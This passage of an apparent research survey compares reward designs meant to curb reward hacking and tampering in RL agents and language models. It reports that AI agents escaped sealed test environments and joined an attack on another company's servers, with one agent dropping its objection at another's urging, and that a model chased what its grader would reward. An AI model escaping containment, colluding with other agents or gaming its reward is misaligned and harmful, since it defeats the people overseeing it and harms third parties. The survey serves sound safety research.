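This design protects against one corrupted channel, but not against a fault that affects all the channels, such as Metoyer's reset, unless the agent would lose enough by using the reset.

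*Hedonic Loops and Taming RL* argues that limited goals should give an agent less reason to seek power, particularly if they are easy to meet and a wide range of outcomes is good enough. For example, an agent that must keep a room at exactly 20 degrees can always gain by measuring and controlling the temperature more precisely, while one that accepts anything from 18 to 22 soon has little left to gain. The essay doesn't test how much limited goals would reduce power-seeking.

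Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* applies a similar idea to models that already have unintended goals. If a model wants something cheap, such as a blog where it can keep expressing itself, its developer could provide it. This might also reduce reward hacking, though not in a model that wants as many points as possible. If a model wants only ten points and already has them, it gains nothing by cheating for more, so even a weak wish to be helpful could guide its behaviour.

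Redwood Research acknowledges that a satisfied model might try less hard, though it thinks a little training could plausibly fix this. More ambitious unintended goals might also take over once the ones that are easy to satisfy are met. And the approach wouldn't make AIs safe once they were vastly more powerful than humanity.

The loss of effort could be serious if a model hasn't learned its task yet, as with Metoyer's agents. Satisfying a model's wants is probably safer once it knows how to do the task and has some other reason to do it.

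### Changing the weights while the agent runs

A designer may discover after training that one of several rewards was a mistake. An ordinary agent would need more training to lose that reward's influence, but an agent with reward bases, the separately learned values that Millidge and colleagues proposed, would not. If the total reward is w₁R₁ + w₂R₂, then under a fixed policy

V(s) = w₁V₁(s) + w₂V₂(s)

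This works because value is an average of sums of rewards, and the parts of a sum can be added up separately. The same applies to the values of actions. Suppose a robot in a hallway can go left towards a charger or right towards a dirty room. The weights on charging and cleaning are 0.2 and 1 when its battery is full, and 1 and 0.2 when it is low.

| Action | Charging value | Cleaning value | Total, full battery | Total, low battery |
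|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go left | 6 | 1 | 2.2 | 6.2 |
| Go right | 0 | 5 | 5 | 1 |

The robot changes direction as soon as its battery runs low, without learning anything new. If the charging reward turned out to be corrupt, the designer could set its weight to zero, and the robot would also stop the habit it had learned from that reward.

*Hedonic Loops and Taming RL* describes picking the action with the highest total as optimal, but this is guaranteed only if the robot then behaves as it did before. Suppose a second charger is behind the door on the right, but the robot has never used it because it always starts cleaning. The charging value of going right is then 0, although a robot with different habits might get 9. The new weights change the robot's choice immediately, but the values behind that choice still reflect its old habits.

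The essay also discusses a branch of reinforcement learning, developed mainly by Emo Todorov, in which policies can be combined. A commenter objects that a driver choosing between left and right at a junction shouldn't steer between the two. They suggest that each drive could favour a plan and the agent could pick one at random. A network with memory could then settle into the basin of attraction for a left turn and complete the turn. Another commenter points to the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain that are thought to let one plan through and suppress its rivals.

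This objection applies to blending actions, not to adding values. The robot in the hallway adds its values and then goes all the way left or all the way right. Combining policies is more ambitious, and the essay describes as speculative the evidence that it would work in large systems.

Adjustable weights give the agent something else to tamper with. People sometimes manipulate their own regulatory loops, as when someone with bulimia vomits after eating, getting some relief from hunger while absorbing fewer calories. A designer can also turn down a reward only if it has its own weight. Late in training, OpenAI's o3 seemed to increasingly pursue what its grader would reward, but nobody had built a control for that.

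### A few drives in charge of a large network

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador thinks AI designers should learn from how drives such as hunger control the brain. The Transmitter's *What AI can learn from hunger* (2026) begins with an incident in July 2026, when about 1,200 OpenAI agents were taking a cybersecurity test in environments that should have been sealed. They broke out, and roughly 700 joined a several-day attack on the servers of another company, Hugging Face. Almost none tried to alert a human, and one that wrote, "We should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm," went back to work when another urged it to continue.

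Zador concludes that the agents knew they were breaking the rules but didn't care. By "know", he means that the system represents the fact somewhere, and by "care", that the fact changes what the system does. He argues that in biological brains a small set of wants has lasting control over a much larger cognitive system, whereas in language models a final round of training adds helpful and harmless behaviour as a surface layer that is easy to remove.

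By Zador's definition, the agents that walked away did care, and the one that objected may have cared until another agent changed its mind. The problem seems to be more that the models' relevant motive was too weak or didn't last than that they had none.

Steve Byrnes's series *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety* describes how brains might maintain such control. It divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, and a steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. When an animal is undernourished, the steering subsystem makes it feel hungry and starts rewarding the cortex for getting food. It also reduces fertility, growth and sensitivity to pain. The cortex has to learn where to find food without having to learn that food is rewarding.

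Asterisk's *the sweet lesson of neuroscience* compares the cortex to an untrained neural network and the steering subsystem, which evolution produced, to a set of hand-written rules. The steering subsystem can change a little during life, but far less than the cortex. If an AI had the same structure, further learning could change how it pursued its goals without rewriting the rules that reward it.

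According to the summary in *new version of intro to brain like agi safety*, Byrnes's central claim is that brain-like AI will have an explicit reward function, and that designing it well is critical for alignment. This is difficult because its rules have to work before the learning subsystem has developed any useful concepts. Evolution's rule for food relies on rough signs of energy, such as taste, so saccharin can trigger the reward while providing almost no energy. A rule that rewards an AI for helping people would need to recognise help, which is much harder to detect than sweetness.

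Hunger is an awkward model for a drive that can't be overruled, because Rossi and Stutz's self-depriving rats gave up food for brain stimulation while still hungry. A small set of drives can therefore control a large learning system for a lifetime in ordinary conditions and still fail when the reward channel is tampered with directly.

One possible safeguard is to find the network's concept of its own reward and hold that concept's value at zero. This might make the network earn less reward, as Claude Fable 5 did in training when its representation of the grader was suppressed.

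It is also unclear how much of human morality comes from innate drives. People learn many of their values from their culture and by reasoning about what is fair. A language model might learn these values from text without needing a steering subsystem. The Hugging Face incident shows that learning a rule isn't enough to make a model follow it, but people also break rules they have learned, even though they have a steering subsystem.

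*Artificial Id* (2026) proposes a similar division for AI agents. An "id" maintains the conditions the system needs to keep running and influences what it continues to pursue, while an "ego" turns that influence into reasoning and actions. The id can adapt, but it can't expand its own authority, because an external check decides which actions the system may carry out. Nobody has tested the combined system. The external check would also have to withstand attempts to bypass it, unlike the sealed environments in OpenAI's test.

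The table compares how these designs deal with four of the failures described so far.

| Design | Reachable sensor | Resettable need | Need that never satiates | Learned reward-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value reinforcement learning | Removes the motive to tamper, in one-step problems | Untested | Doesn't address it | Untested |
| Decoupled approval | Works if tampering affects all ratings equally | Untested | Doesn't address it | Untested |
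| MONA | Helps if tampering takes several steps | Little help if the reset takes one step | Doesn't address it | Removes only the incentive for multi-step cheating |
| Several limited needs | Limits the gain from each sensor | Fails unless resets are costly | Prevents it, if every need has a limit | May help if the model wants only a limited amount of reward |
| Reward bases | Designer can ignore a corrupt reward | Doesn't prevent resets | Designer can lower its weight | Helps only if reward-seeking has its own weight |
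| Separate drives | Fails if the agent can fool the drives' sensors | Fails if the agent can reach the drives | Other drives may not be strong enough | Untested |
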